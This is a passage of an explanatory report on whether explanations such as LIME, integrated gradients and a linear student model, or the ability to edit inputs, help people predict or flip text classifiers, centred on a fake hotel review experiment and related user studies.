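# Editing inputs and asking "what if" as a way to explain a classifier: what experiments with people show

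## What does it mean to explain a classifier by letting people edit its input?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input, such as a review or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers usually try to explain a classifier by giving people something to read, such as a list of influential words or a passage with highlighting. Another approach is to let people change the input, see what happens to the output, and form their own idea of what the model responds to. The main experiments on how well this works date from 2009 to 2024 and use models that are small by the standards of 2026.

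*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reports one such experiment, using classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Suppose a review begins with "My husband and I" and the classifier labels it fake. A participant who suspects that the mention of a spouse contributed to the label might change the phrase to "We". The rules allow this because the edited review still describes the same stay. Three seconds after the last keystroke, the screen shows the new prediction and the new confidence, which is the probability the model gives to the class it predicts. If the confidence in "fake" has dropped, the suspicion gains some support. If it hasn't changed, the participant can restore the original phrase and try another edit.

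But a drop would not show that the classifier had responded to the mention of the husband. The edit replaces four words with one, and the classifier may have responded to "My" instead. To find out, the participant has to make another, smaller edit.

The participant here has query access, which means they can submit inputs of their choice and see the model's output. Using query access to learn how a model behaves is called probing, or what-if exploration, and an edit that changes the predicted class is called a flip. *Interacting with Predictions* (Krause, Perer and Ng, 2016) presented Prospector, a probing tool that let data scientists change the values in a patient record and see how the prediction changed. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) did the same for many more kinds of model, and *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) added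 an editor for text. The makers of these tools supported them with case studies and usability sessions, which can show that practitioners find a tool useful but not whether they would have learned as much from an explanation on paper.

### What a static explanation contains

A program computes a static explanation in advance, for a reader who cannot change the input. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it counted towards the prediction. Readers often see these scores as highlighting. On a sample screen from the hotel-review experiment, for instance, the highlighting links "My" and "family" to the fake class.

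Two attribution methods come up repeatedly in the experiments. One is LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced. LIME makes many copies of a text with words dropped at random, runs the classifier on every copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Each word's weight in the linear model is its score. LIME fits the weights by minimising the sum, over all copies z, of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the classifier's probability, g(z) is the linear model's estimate of it, and π(z) shrinks as the copy gets further from the original. LIME also limits how many words can have a non-zero weight, so that the result stays readable.

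The other method, integrated gradients, comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). It moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the real input and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way. The features' scores sum to the difference between the outputs for the two inputs. For example, suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its single input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a method that uses only the slope there gives x a score of 0, even though the output is 1 entirely because of x. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes from a baseline of 0 to 2 and gives x a score of 1.

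LIME and integrated gradients both rely on what-if comparisons. LIME automates probing. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a run with 5,000 altered copies, far more than a person would make of a hotel review by hand, that took under three seconds on a laptop. Integrated gradients rests on a single comparison with the baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues defend by pointing out that people assign blame by imagining the cause absent. Static attribution and probing therefore differ in who picks the comparisons and how much of the result the person sees. The reader of a LIME explanation gets a few numbers that summarize thousands of random deletions. Someone with query access sees far fewer comparisons, but sees them in full and chose each one for a reason.

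It is hard to judge in advance whether LIME or editing by hand is better. LIME only deletes words, so a reader has to guess what would happen if "My husband and I" were replaced with "We". But Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The LIME explanation of one prediction put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from message headers that are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Someone editing the post would probably have started with the words about God, and might never have touched the header.

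Some writers want to combine the two. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, object that many leading explanation methods are one-off, and they built a system that answers follow-up "What if?" questions. They call an explanation interactive only if the reader can change its content; if the reader can only click through fixed explanations, just the interface is interactive. Query access is more basic than either, because it needs only a text box and a read-out, with no explanation algorithm.

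### How researchers test what people have learned

People who have studied a model may feel that they understand it, but researchers want stronger evidence than that feeling. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two tests that have shaped most of the later work. In one, forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation, then predicts the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the model is wrong. For example, if the classifier calls a genuine review fake, the correct answer is "fake". Simulation accuracy is the share of a person's predictions that match the model's output.

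Doshi-Velez and Kim's other test is counterfactual simulation. They had in mind an editing task, in which a person is given the input, the output and the explanation and works out what to change to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, replaced the editing with prediction. Their participants saw a version of an input that an algorithm had altered, and predicted the model's output for it. They made this change because ready-made edits are easier to collect and score in quantity than edits people invent themselves. The newer meaning has remained in use, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a study of language models that answer questions, defines counterfactual simulation as predicting the answer to a changed question. This report uses the term in that newer sense from here on.

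Hase and Bansal's experiment is a good specimen of the ordinary design with static explanations. They recruited 32 undergraduates, each with at least one course in computer science or statistics, and taught them about two kinds of classifier. One sorted single sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. The other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They tried five types of explanation:

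- LIME, with five features.
- Anchor, a short rule (for text, the presence of certain words) under which the prediction very probably stays the same.
- Decision Boundary, a series of small changes leading from the input to a version with the opposite prediction.
- Prototype, which shows the reference case that the model treats as most similar to the input.
- Composite, a combination of the other four.

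In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with their true labels and the classifier's predictions. They then put the examples away and predicted the classifier's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the output on the same new inputs again, with no explanations in view. The change in accuracy between the two rounds estimates the effect of the explanations. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the output on an altered input in two rounds, first without and then with an explanation of the prediction for the original.

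The forward test withholds explanations because they can give away the answer. Hase and Bansal displayed LIME explanations with the model's predicted output, so a participant who saw one during the test could copy the answer. Highlighting alone can also reveal the prediction if most of the coloured words have the colour of one class. Three earlier studies had used the same items for both explanation and prediction. The counterfactual test avoids the problem because its explanations concern the original input, whose prediction the participant already knows. Researchers still follow this rule. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which uses language models as stand-ins for human participants, allows explanations while the stand-in learns but never while it is tested.

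The drawback of the rule is that a forward test without explanations measures what people remember and can apply to a new case. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants reported trouble remembering what they had learned. An explanation that helps only while people are looking at it, as a map does, would show no benefit in such a test.

Another precaution guards against people matching the classifier's answers by coincidence. The film-review classifier was right about 81% of the time, so a person who ignored it and correctly judged whether each review was favourable would match it on about four items out of five. Hase and Bansal therefore chose the items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which would lower that person's score to 50%.

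For text, with forward and counterfactual tests taken together, participants averaged 62.67% before they saw any explanations. The changes afterwards were small.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | ±9.58 | 0.834 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | ±9.43 | 0.704 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | ±9.67 | 0.421 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | ±13.25 | 0.756 |
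| Composite | +3.80 | ±11.09 | 0.486 |

None of these differs reliably from zero. But the intervals are wide enough that a real gain of ten points from any of the five would also fit the data, and Hase and Bansal advise caution. All ten groups received explanations in the second half, so no group reread the 16 examples without them, and part of any gain in the forward test could come from the second reading. This favours the explanations, so the near-zero figures for text are harder to blame on an unfair test.

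LIME did better on the census data, raising accuracy by 11.25 points from a baseline of 70.74% (p = 0.014). When Hase and Bansal pooled the text and census data, prototype explanations raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.53 points (p = 0.032). But they made twenty comparisons on overlapping data, and about one in twenty would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance, so neither result is strong evidence that the explanations help.

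Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 7, but their ratings did not indicate whether they would then predict correctly. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. So asking people whether an explanation helped them is a poor substitute for testing them.

One of the failures shows a limit of static explanations, which don't let readers test their own edits. The classifier labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." positive, but it labeled the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. Even with explanations, only 7 of 13 responses were correct. The Anchor rule consisted of the word "bittersweet", which the altered sentence did not contain, so the rule no longer applied. LIME gave tiny weights to five words, including the three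 that had changed, and those weights did not suggest a flip. A participant able to query the classifier could have swapped one word at a time to find out which change mattered.

### Three uses of editing in a study

Editing can do three different jobs in an experiment, and much of the confusion about the results comes from running them together.

Editing inputs can be a way to learn. Participants edit inputs during training, watch the outputs, and later take a test. Researchers want to know whether they do better than people who could not edit.

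Editing can measure what people have learned about a model. In the test, participants edit inputs to lower the model's confidence or flip its prediction, and the score is the size of the drop or the share of inputs flipped. This is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim first meant by counterfactual simulation. Arora and colleagues returned to editing as a measure because they thought prediction was too coarse. A person may have learned that certain words push the model towards "fake" without being able to weigh all the words in a review and predict the verdict. An editing task captures this partial knowledge, which a prediction task may miss, though it is debatable whether this is the right kind of knowledge.

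Input editing can also be a baseline that explanations must beat. Anyone who can run a classifier can give people a text box for editing its input. If people learn a good deal from the box alone, an explanation algorithm is worth adding only if it helps them learn more. This baseline is harder to beat than the one in Hase and Bansal's study, which was 16 fixed examples that the participants didn't choose.

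The hotel-review experiment used editing in all three ways. Every participant could query the classifier during training and had to edit reviews in the test. The control group saw no highlighting but could still query the classifier.

### Four conditions to compare

Studies differ in what they give participants, mainly in whether participants have query access and whether they get an explanation.

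| | No explanation | Static explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **No query access** | A | B |
| **Query access** | C | D |

People in cell A normally see some inputs with the model's predictions, as in the first half of Hase and Bansal's tests. People in B see the same kind of examples with explanations attached. Those in C can try their own inputs but get no explanation, and those in D can try their own inputs and also get explanations. In D, a program may recompute the highlighting after each edit, as it did in the hotel-review experiment, so the explanation is static only in the sense that the reader cannot influence how it is made.

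Comparing C with B shows whether probing beats explanation, and comparing D with C shows whether explanation adds anything to probing. The measured benefit of an explanation can depend on which conditions are compared. Suppose simulation accuracy is 55% in A and 65% in each of B, C and D. A researcher who ran only A and B would report that explanations add ten percentage points, while one who ran only C and D would report that they add nothing. Both would be right, and their results would probably differ because probing had already taught people whatever the explanation contained. But C and D would also tie if the explanation were useless to everybody, and a researcher would need A and B to distinguish the two cases.

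Comparing C with B is difficult because each edit shows the participant one more input with its output. People who probe therefore usually see more of the model's behaviour than people who read, and they may also spend longer on the task. If C produces better results, the cause may be the extra examples or time, and choosing one's own inputs may have contributed little. A careful study has to equalise the number of examples and the time spent, or at least report them.

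An example from Tenney and colleagues gives a reason to hope that D will come out best. A film-review classifier had correctly labelled the sentence "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as negative, and highlighting suggested that "not" and "ultimate" mattered. When they deleted "not", the prediction became strongly positive. When they instead replaced "ultimate" with "worst", it became mildly positive, as it should. The highlighting helped them choose which words to edit, and the edits showed how those words affected the prediction. However, they had developed the tool themselves, and it would take an experiment to find out whether ordinary participants work this way.

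Hase and Bansal's study covers cells A and B, and the hotel-review experiment covers C and D. The two studies used different tasks, models and participants, so comparing B with C would require a single study that includes both conditions.

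## Did explanations help people predict a text classifier they could also query?

Explanations helped little, if at all, in the hotel-review experiment that Arora and colleagues published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2022. Every participant could query the classifier, and some also received explanations. The groups with explanations correctly predicted the classifier's output on 53% to 61% of reviews, and the groups without them on 55% to 57%. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

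### Why fake hotel reviews?

Ott, Choi and colleagues created the task in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011). To get reviews that were certainly fake, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, a dollar each for 400 reviews. Each worker had to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a glowing review written as if by a customer. One begins, "My husband and I stayed at the James Chicago Hotel for our anniversary." For the genuine half, they took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels, leaving out first-time reviewers because new accounts are more likely to post fakes. *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2013) added fake negative reviews. The set that Arora and colleagues used has 1,600 reviews, half of them genuine.

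People are bad at telling the two kinds apart. Ott and colleagues gave 160 of the positive reviews to three undergraduates, who got 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% right. Only the best score was reliably above chance. Arora and colleagues put human accuracy at about 60%, slightly higher than the three scores' average of 57.3%.

The two classifiers in the experiment do much better. One is a logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review:

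P(fake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)))

Here wᵢ is the weight of word i, b is a constant, and xᵢ measures how prominent the word is in the review and is lower for words that are common in all reviews. Word order makes no difference. This classifier was right on 87.8% of reviews. The other classifier is BERT, a neural network for language that Google released in 2018. BERT processes each word in the context of the words around it, so it has no single list of word weights that a person could look up. After further training on the hotel reviews, it was right on 89.8%.

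Arora and colleagues chose the task because of this gap between people and classifiers. The classifiers must respond to patterns that people miss, so people could learn something from a good explanation. A hard task also stops participants from scoring well just by judging the reviews themselves, a problem Hase and Bansal had prevented by balancing their items.

The protection is only partial, though. Suppose a participant ignores BERT, judges each review on its merits, and is right 60% of the time. If the participant's mistakes are unrelated to BERT's, both will be right or both wrong on 0.6 × 0.898 + 0.4 × 0.102, or about 58%, of reviews. At the undergraduates' average accuracy of 57.3%, the figure is 56%. So a person who had learned nothing about BERT could be expected to match it on 56% to 58% of typical reviews from this set. The range is the same for the logistic regression.

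Arora and colleagues also argue that, because people are so bad at spotting fake reviews, they have no preconceptions to confuse with what they learn about the classifier. That seems too strong, since people do have ideas about what a fake review looks like, though poor ones. All three undergraduates leaned towards calling reviews genuine, and one called fewer than 12% fake when half were.

### What the participants did

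Each session lasted about 90 minutes and covered 30 reviews, 20 for training and 10 for testing. A training review went like this:

1. The participant read the review and guessed whether the classifier labelled it genuine or fake.
2. The screen showed the classifier's prediction and its confidence. In the groups with explanations, highlighting appeared too.
3. The participant edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence in that prediction, while the prediction, the confidence and any highlighting kept updating.
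4. The editing ended when the prediction flipped or three minutes ran out.

Participants saw one test review after every two training reviews, with the same steps but no highlighting. The prediction and confidence still updated as they edited the test review, so they could keep learning from their own queries. Arora and colleagues alternated training and testing because Hase and Bansal's participants had complained of forgetting what they learned before they could use it.

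Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so they saw the classifier's output for about 225 different inputs, many more than the 16 examples in Hase and Bansal's forward test. But those inputs were variations on only 30 reviews. From an edit such as changing "My husband and I" to "We", the participant learns only how a few words affect the output for one review.

People could paraphrase a review and cut or change details unrelated to the stay. They had to preserve the reviewer's opinion of the hotel, whether positive, negative or mixed, and could not invent anything that affected it, such as an unfriendly employee. Arora and colleagues discarded a submission if half the original words were gone, or if the number of word changes exceeded 90% of the review's length. They then read the remaining edits and rejected any that broke the rules.

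Without such rules, people could flip a prediction by writing a different review. But the rules also forbid clearing the box and typing one word at a time to see which way each word moves the prediction, which may be the fastest way to learn how a linear classifier behaves.

The 173 participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, each with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rating of at least 99%. Ott and colleagues had given up on using workers from the same site as judges because some seemed to pick answers at random to earn money faster. Arora and colleagues screened applicants on two trial reviews to avoid this problem. They turned away anyone who guessed within five seconds, skipped the editing, or made edits that were ungrammatical or changed the reviewer's experience.

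Participants earned $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each flip. Someone who improved from 57% to 67% correct would make three more correct guesses and earn another 30 cents. Participants therefore had little financial reason to learn to predict the classifier, and they spent most of the session trying to lower its confidence.

### The seven groups

Arora and colleagues randomly assigned participants to seven groups of 25, but two people in one group were excluded for breaking the rules.

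| Classifier | Arm | What participants saw besides the prediction and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Control | Nothing |
| Logistic regression | Feature coefficients | Highlighting based on the classifier's own word weights |
| BERT | Control | Nothing |
| BERT | LIME | Highlighting based on LIME scores |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | Highlighting based on integrated-gradients scores |
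| BERT | Linear student | Highlighting based on the word weights of a simpler model that imitates BERT |
| BERT | Linear student with global cues | The same highlighting, plus a list of 40 words |

For the logistic regression, the coefficients are the weights wᵢ in the formula above. The classifier consists of these weights and a constant, so the highlighting can't misrepresent it. If explanations of this kind don't help people predict the classifier, inaccuracy isn't the reason.

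BERT has no such weights, so any highlighting has to come from a separate calculation. LIME and integrated gradients repeat that calculation for each review. A word that counts towards "fake" in one review may count for little in the next, and participants had to work out for themselves which patterns were general.

The linear student was meant to give participants the general patterns directly. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model, with one weight per word, to reproduce BERT's predictions. The original 1,600 reviews were too few for this, so they downloaded about 13,700 more hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and ran BERT on all of them. They did not need to know which reviews were genuine, because the student was trained to imitate BERT, including its mistakes.

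The student's weights are the same for every review, so a participant who remembers that a word pushed towards "fake" can apply this to the next review. In the last arm, participants also saw the global cues, the 20 words with the largest weights towards each class. These stayed on screen during training but were not shown during the test.

The student agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews. This suggests that word weights alone are enough to predict BERT most of the time, if a computer adds them up. The figure may overstate how well the student predicts BERT, since these reviews come from the same collection as the training data. Most TripAdvisor reviews are also presumably genuine, and if BERT labelled most of them genuine, even a model that always answered "genuine" would often agree with it. Still, people could probably have learned a good deal about BERT from a list of weighted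 words.

### How Arora and colleagues estimated the effect

They also divided the participants into five cohorts. Everyone got the same 20 training reviews, but each cohort had its own test reviews, so that the conclusions would not rest on ten test items that happened to be easy or hard. To separate the effect of an explanation from the luck of the cohort, they used a mixed-effects model, a regression that includes a term for the group a participant belongs to:

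y = β₀ + β_treatment · x_treatment + α_cohort · x_cohort

The outcome y is simulation accuracy, and the researchers fitted the same model to two measures of editing success. β₀ is the level for the control group. x_treatment is 1 for people who received the explanation and 0 for the control group, so β_treatment is the estimated effect of the explanation. x_cohort indicates the cohort, and α_cohort is how far that cohort tends to score above or below the rest. Suppose the control group averages 57%, one cohort's harder reviews lower everyone's accuracy by two points, and an explanation raises it by three. People in that cohort who receive the explanation should then average 58%. The regression attributes the two-point loss to the cohort and the three-point gain to the explanation.

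Arora and colleagues combined the guesses from training and test reviews into one score. They could do this because, in both phases, participants guessed on each review before any highlighting appeared on it, so all 30 guesses tested what the participant had learned from earlier reviews.

### The results

| Classifier and arm | Simulation accuracy, % (95% interval) | Estimated effect, points (95% interval) |
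|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: control | 54.5 (51.0 to 58.0) | – |
| Logistic regression: feature coefficients | 53.1 (50.0 to 57.0) | +2.3 (−2.1 to 6.7) |
| BERT: control | 57.1 (54.0 to 61.0) | – |
| BERT: LIME | 56.4 (53.0 to 60.0) | 0.0 (−5.5 to 5.4) |
| BERT: integrated gradients | 56.6 (54.0 to 60.0) | −1.2 (−9.9 to 3.1) |
| BERT: linear student | 60.5 (57.0 to 64.0) | +3.4 (−2.0 to 8.8) |
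| BERT: linear student with global cues | 55.7 (51.0 to 60.0) | −1.7 (−6.9 to 3.6) |

Every interval in the last column includes zero, so no explanation produced a reliable gain.

For the logistic regression, people who saw the coefficients scored 1.4 points below the control group, but the mixed-effects estimate is 2.3 points above it. Adjusting for cohorts can change an estimate, but 3.7 points is a large change when people were assigned to groups at random, and Arora and colleagues do not comment on it. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because neither number is distinguishable from zero.

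The scores are also low in absolute terms. Arora and colleagues describe them as slightly better than random guessing, which may overstate them. A person who ignored BERT and judged the reviews themselves would be expected to match it on 56% to 58% of them, and four of the five BERT groups scored between 55.7% and 57.1%. Both logistic-regression groups scored below that range. The comparison is rough because it uses the accuracy of three students who judged only positive reviews, but it gives little reason to think that most participants had learned to predict the classifier, with or without explanations.

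The combined score may, however, understate what participants learned from the explanations. They had seen none when they made their first guess, so the explanation groups started with no advantage over the control groups. Averaged over the session, participants had seen only ten explained reviews before each guess. If the benefit of an explanation grew steadily from zero to eight points over the session, the combined score would show a gain of about four. Separate scores for the first ten and last ten guesses would show such growth, but Arora and colleagues report only the combined figure.

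### How large a benefit could the experiment have missed?

An arm with 25 people making 30 guesses each yields 750 guesses. If the guesses were independent and each had a 57% chance of being correct, the standard error of the arm's score would be √(0.57 × 0.43 / 750), or about 1.8 percentage points. The difference between two such arms has a standard error √2 times as large, about 2.6 points.

An effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, roughly seven points here, for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold. An explanation that raised accuracy by four points would have reached significance only about one time in three.

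This calculation is optimistic because guesses by the same person are not independent. Some people read more carefully than others, so 30 guesses from one person contain less information than 30 guesses from 30 people. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (30 − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two guesses by the same participant. Even if ρ were 0.05, the variance would be 2.45 times as large, and the smallest gain the experiment could reliably detect would rise from seven points to eleven.

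It isn't clear how far the published intervals allow for this. Most of the intervals for single arms are about ±3.5 points, which is what 750 independent guesses would give. The regression formula has a term for the cohort but none for the individual participant. The intervals may still be about right if participants hardly differed in skill, which is plausible if nobody had learned much. Otherwise, they are too narrow.

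Judging by the intervals alone, the linear student is the explanation most likely to have helped. Its estimated gain is 3.4 points, with an interval from a loss of 2.0 to a gain of 8.8. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a gain of five points, which would be worth having when the control group is only seven points above chance.

The true gain is probably smaller, for two reasons. First, this was the largest of five estimates, and the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Second, participants who saw the same highlighting along with the global cues, a list of 40 influential words, scored 55.7%, below the control group. The list might have distracted them, but if the highlighting had really taught people to predict BERT, it would be strange for the list to undo the benefit. The two linear-student groups together averaged about 58.1%, one point above the control.

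For the other explanations, the intervals include gains of up to 6.7 points from the logistic-regression coefficients, 5.4 from LIME, 3.6 from the global cues and 3.1 from integrated gradients. These results make a gain of ten points over a whole session unlikely for any of them. Hase and Bansal could not draw the same conclusion for text because their intervals were about twice as wide.

### Is this a stronger negative result than earlier ones?

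Arora and colleagues think so. They compare their experiment with Hase and Bansal's and with *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), which tested a system that answers questions about images. People could predict that system's answers and failures better than chance, and they improved after training to become familiar with it. Explanations didn't help them further, even though they could see the explanations during the test.

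Arora and colleagues argue that their participants had much more opportunity to learn, because they could edit a review and see how both the prediction and the explanation changed. This answers some objections that a defender of explanations could raise to the earlier results. Participants saw far more than 16 examples and did not have to remember everything until a final test. They also used the highlighting, since they edited highlighted words more often than expected by chance.

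The control group could also query the classifier, so an explanation had to help people beyond what they could learn by probing. Hase and Bansal used an easier test, in which nobody had query access and they compared the same people's scores before and after seeing explanations. Failing the harder test is weaker evidence that an explanation is useless, because the control group might have learned by probing everything the highlighting could have shown them.

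If the explanations contained information useful for prediction, and probing had already taught it to the control group, that group should have predicted well. It scored only 57.1%, which left plenty of room to improve. More likely, neither probing nor highlighting taught people to predict the classifier.

A different objection to the design seems more serious to me because it applies to every arm. Participants spent their training time trying to lower the classifier's confidence, which requires finding one or two words that matter in the review at hand, whereas predicting the classifier on a new review requires knowing which words matter across reviews and how they balance out. Another group might have learned more from the same highlighting if their instructions and pay had directed them towards prediction.

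Arora and colleagues make a better argument from the logistic regression. Researchers often regard linear models as interpretable without further help, but the regression's own coefficients did not help people predict its output. LIME may have failed to help people predict BERT because it describes BERT badly, but that explanation can't apply to the coefficients, which are part of the model itself.

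They also state that no one had tested whether explanations of a linear bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, help people predict it. The nearest precedent for text is Nguyen's *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (2018). Nguyen trained a logistic regression and a neural network to classify film reviews and newsgroup posts, and computed explanations for both. In one experiment, crowdworkers saw a text with the most important words highlighted and guessed the classifier's output. But Nguyen used only the neural network in this experiment, so the study does not contradict the claim.

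Nguyen's results show that a negative finding depends on the kind of test. Computer scientists can check highlighting without human participants by deleting the highlighted words and measuring how much the prediction changes. Nguyen found a moderate correlation between how well explanations did on this automatic check and how well they did with people. People in that study could see the highlighting while they guessed, so they could work out the answer from the highlighted words, whereas participants in the hotel-review experiment had to apply what they had learned to a new review.

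Arora and colleagues cite earlier evidence, from outside text, that linear models can be hard to predict. Participants in a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) could predict a linear model of property prices when it used two features but not when it used eight. The fake reviews that Ott and colleagues collected average 116 words. To predict the logistic regression exactly, someone would have to know the weight of every word in the review, including words that had never come up in training, and add the weights up. This makes the failure of the coefficients less surprising, and it suggests the difficulty of the sum mattered more than the quality of the explanation.

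This result is stronger than the earlier ones because it is more precise and covers an explanation that is accurate by construction, but it comes from a different comparison.

### The group without query access

Participants in every arm of the experiment could query the classifier, so the results show only what explanations add to querying. They can't show whether querying is better than reading a static explanation, or even whether querying taught people anything.

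Scores from other studies can't fill the gap. Hase and Bansal's participants, who could not query the classifier, averaged 62.67% on text before they received any explanations, compared with 57.1% for people who probed BERT without explanations. This difference doesn't show that probing does harm, because the participants, reviews and classifiers were different, and Hase and Bansal's average includes the counterfactual test. Their items were also balanced, so a person who ignored the classifier and just judged the reviews would have scored 50%, compared with 56% to 58% in the BERT study.

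Adding the missing groups would not have been expensive, since the whole experiment cost about $4,000, or less than $600 per arm. One group could have read the reviews with the classifier's predictions, and another could have seen highlighting as well. Each reader could have watched a replay of the edits made by someone in a probing group, along with the classifier's outputs, so that both saw the same 225 or so inputs. Any difference in their scores would then have come from choosing the edits rather than from seeing more of them.

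## Did explanations help people change the classifier's output?

One of the five explanations clearly helped people change the classifier's output. In the test phase of the hotel-review experiment, participants who had trained with the linear student's highlighting and the global cues flipped BERT's prediction on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for the BERT control group. Neither group saw an explanation during the test, and the participants trained with the cues were no better than the control group at predicting BERT's output.

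### Two scores for the same edits

Participants edited each review to lower the classifier's confidence in its original prediction. Arora and colleagues measured the share of reviews for which a participant flipped the prediction, and the average confidence removed, which is the mean drop in that confidence across reviews, in percentage points.

On their sample screen, the classifier has labelled a complaint about a hotel as fake. The participant changes "The rooms looked nice" to "The rooms were nice", and the confidence falls by 1.3 points to 96.8%. With only two classes, the label flips only when confidence in the original class drops below 50%, so the participant would still need to lower it by about 47 points. The edit adds 1.3 points to the score for reducing confidence but nothing to the score for flipping the label.

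The effect of an edit also depends on the classifier's initial confidence. A given change in the logistic regression's sum of word weights moves the probability less near 0 or 1 than in the middle. For example, deleting a word that contributed 1 to the sum lowers a confidence of 98% to 94.7%, but it lowers a confidence of 60% to 35.6%, which flips the prediction. A group with more borderline reviews would therefore score higher without being more skilled. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a cohort the same reviews in every arm.

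### The results in both phases

The brackets hold 95% intervals.

| Classifier and arm | Flipped in training, % | Flipped in test, % | Confidence removed in training, points | Confidence removed in test, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: control | 8.2 (5.4 to 11.6) | 15.0 (10.8 to 19.4) | 8.0 (7.0 to 9.0) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.8) |
| Logistic regression: feature coefficients | 36.7 (24.8 to 49.3) | 16.0 (10.8 to 21.6) | 21.3 (19.5 to 23.1) | 8.9 (7.2 to 10.6) |
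| BERT: control | 15.0 (11.6 to 18.8) | 12.4 (7.6 to 18.1) | 10.7 (8.6 to 12.8) | 9.2 (6.6 to 11.9) |
| BERT: LIME | 14.4 (10.5 to 19.5) | 7.7 (4.4 to 11.3) | 10.2 (8.2 to 12.3) | 6.1 (4.1 to 8.2) |
| BERT: integrated gradients | 23.6 (19.4 to 28.0) | 13.6 (8.2 to 19.3) | 16.5 (14.0 to 19.2) | 10.4 (7.7 to 13.3) |
| BERT: linear student | 32.2 (27.1 to 37.3) | 21.3 (15.7 to 27.4) | 22.6 (19.7 to 25.6) | 14.9 (11.6 to 18.4) |
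| BERT: linear student with global cues | 40.6 (32.0 to 49.6) | 31.6 (23.2 to 40.8) | 29.9 (26.8 to 33.0) | 23.6 (19.7 to 27.6) |

It is tempting to read across a row and treat a fall from training to test as forgetting. But the two phases used different reviews. The logistic-regression control group never had an explanation to lose, and its share of flips nearly doubled from training to test while the confidence it removed went down. Perhaps more of the test reviews were borderline. The safer comparison is with the control group in the same phase, which is what the mixed-effects model estimates:

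| Explanation | Effect on flips in training, points | Effect on flips in test, points | Effect on confidence removed in training, points | Effect on confidence removed in test, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature coefficients | +29.3 (16.5 to 42.1) | +2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) | +13.8 (7.6 to 19.9) | +2.9 (−0.2 to 6.0) |
| LIME | −0.5 (−8.6 to 7.6) | −4.4 (−12.5 to 3.7) | −0.3 (−6.4 to 5.7) | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) |
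| Integrated gradients | +8.8 (0.6 to 16.9) | +1.2 (−6.7 to 9.1) | +6.7 (0.7 to 12.6) | +1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) |
| Linear student | +17.1 (8.8 to 25.4) | +7.3 (−0.8 to 15.4) | +11.7 (5.7 to 17.7) | +5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) |
| Linear student with global cues | +25.6 (17.5 to 33.7) | +18.7 (10.8 to 26.6) | +19.1 (13.3 to 25.0) | +14.3 (8.7 to 19.9) |

Participants who could see the logistic regression's coefficients flipped more than four times as many training reviews as the control group. Arora and colleagues call this unsurprising, since the weights are exact and the highlighting shows people which words to change. On the test reviews, where the coefficients were hidden, the same participants flipped 16.0% and the control group 15.0%. They had followed the weights during training but learned too little from them to do much better than the control group without them.

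This may be partly because the highlighting shows weights only for words in the review on the screen. Participants can reuse a weight only if they remember it and either see the word in a later review or think to add it.

LIME made no measurable difference in either phase. In the test, people who had trained with it flipped fewer reviews than the control group, but the interval is too wide to show that LIME hurt their performance. Integrated gradients helped in training but had no detectable effect in the test. The training gain is uncertain because both intervals start less than one point above zero and the table contains twenty comparisons.

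The linear student's highlighting produced a clear gain in training and perhaps a smaller one in the test. Adding the global cues produced the largest gains for BERT in both phases. A typical participant with the cues flipped about three of the ten test reviews, while a typical control participant flipped just over one.

### Which test-phase gains are reliable?

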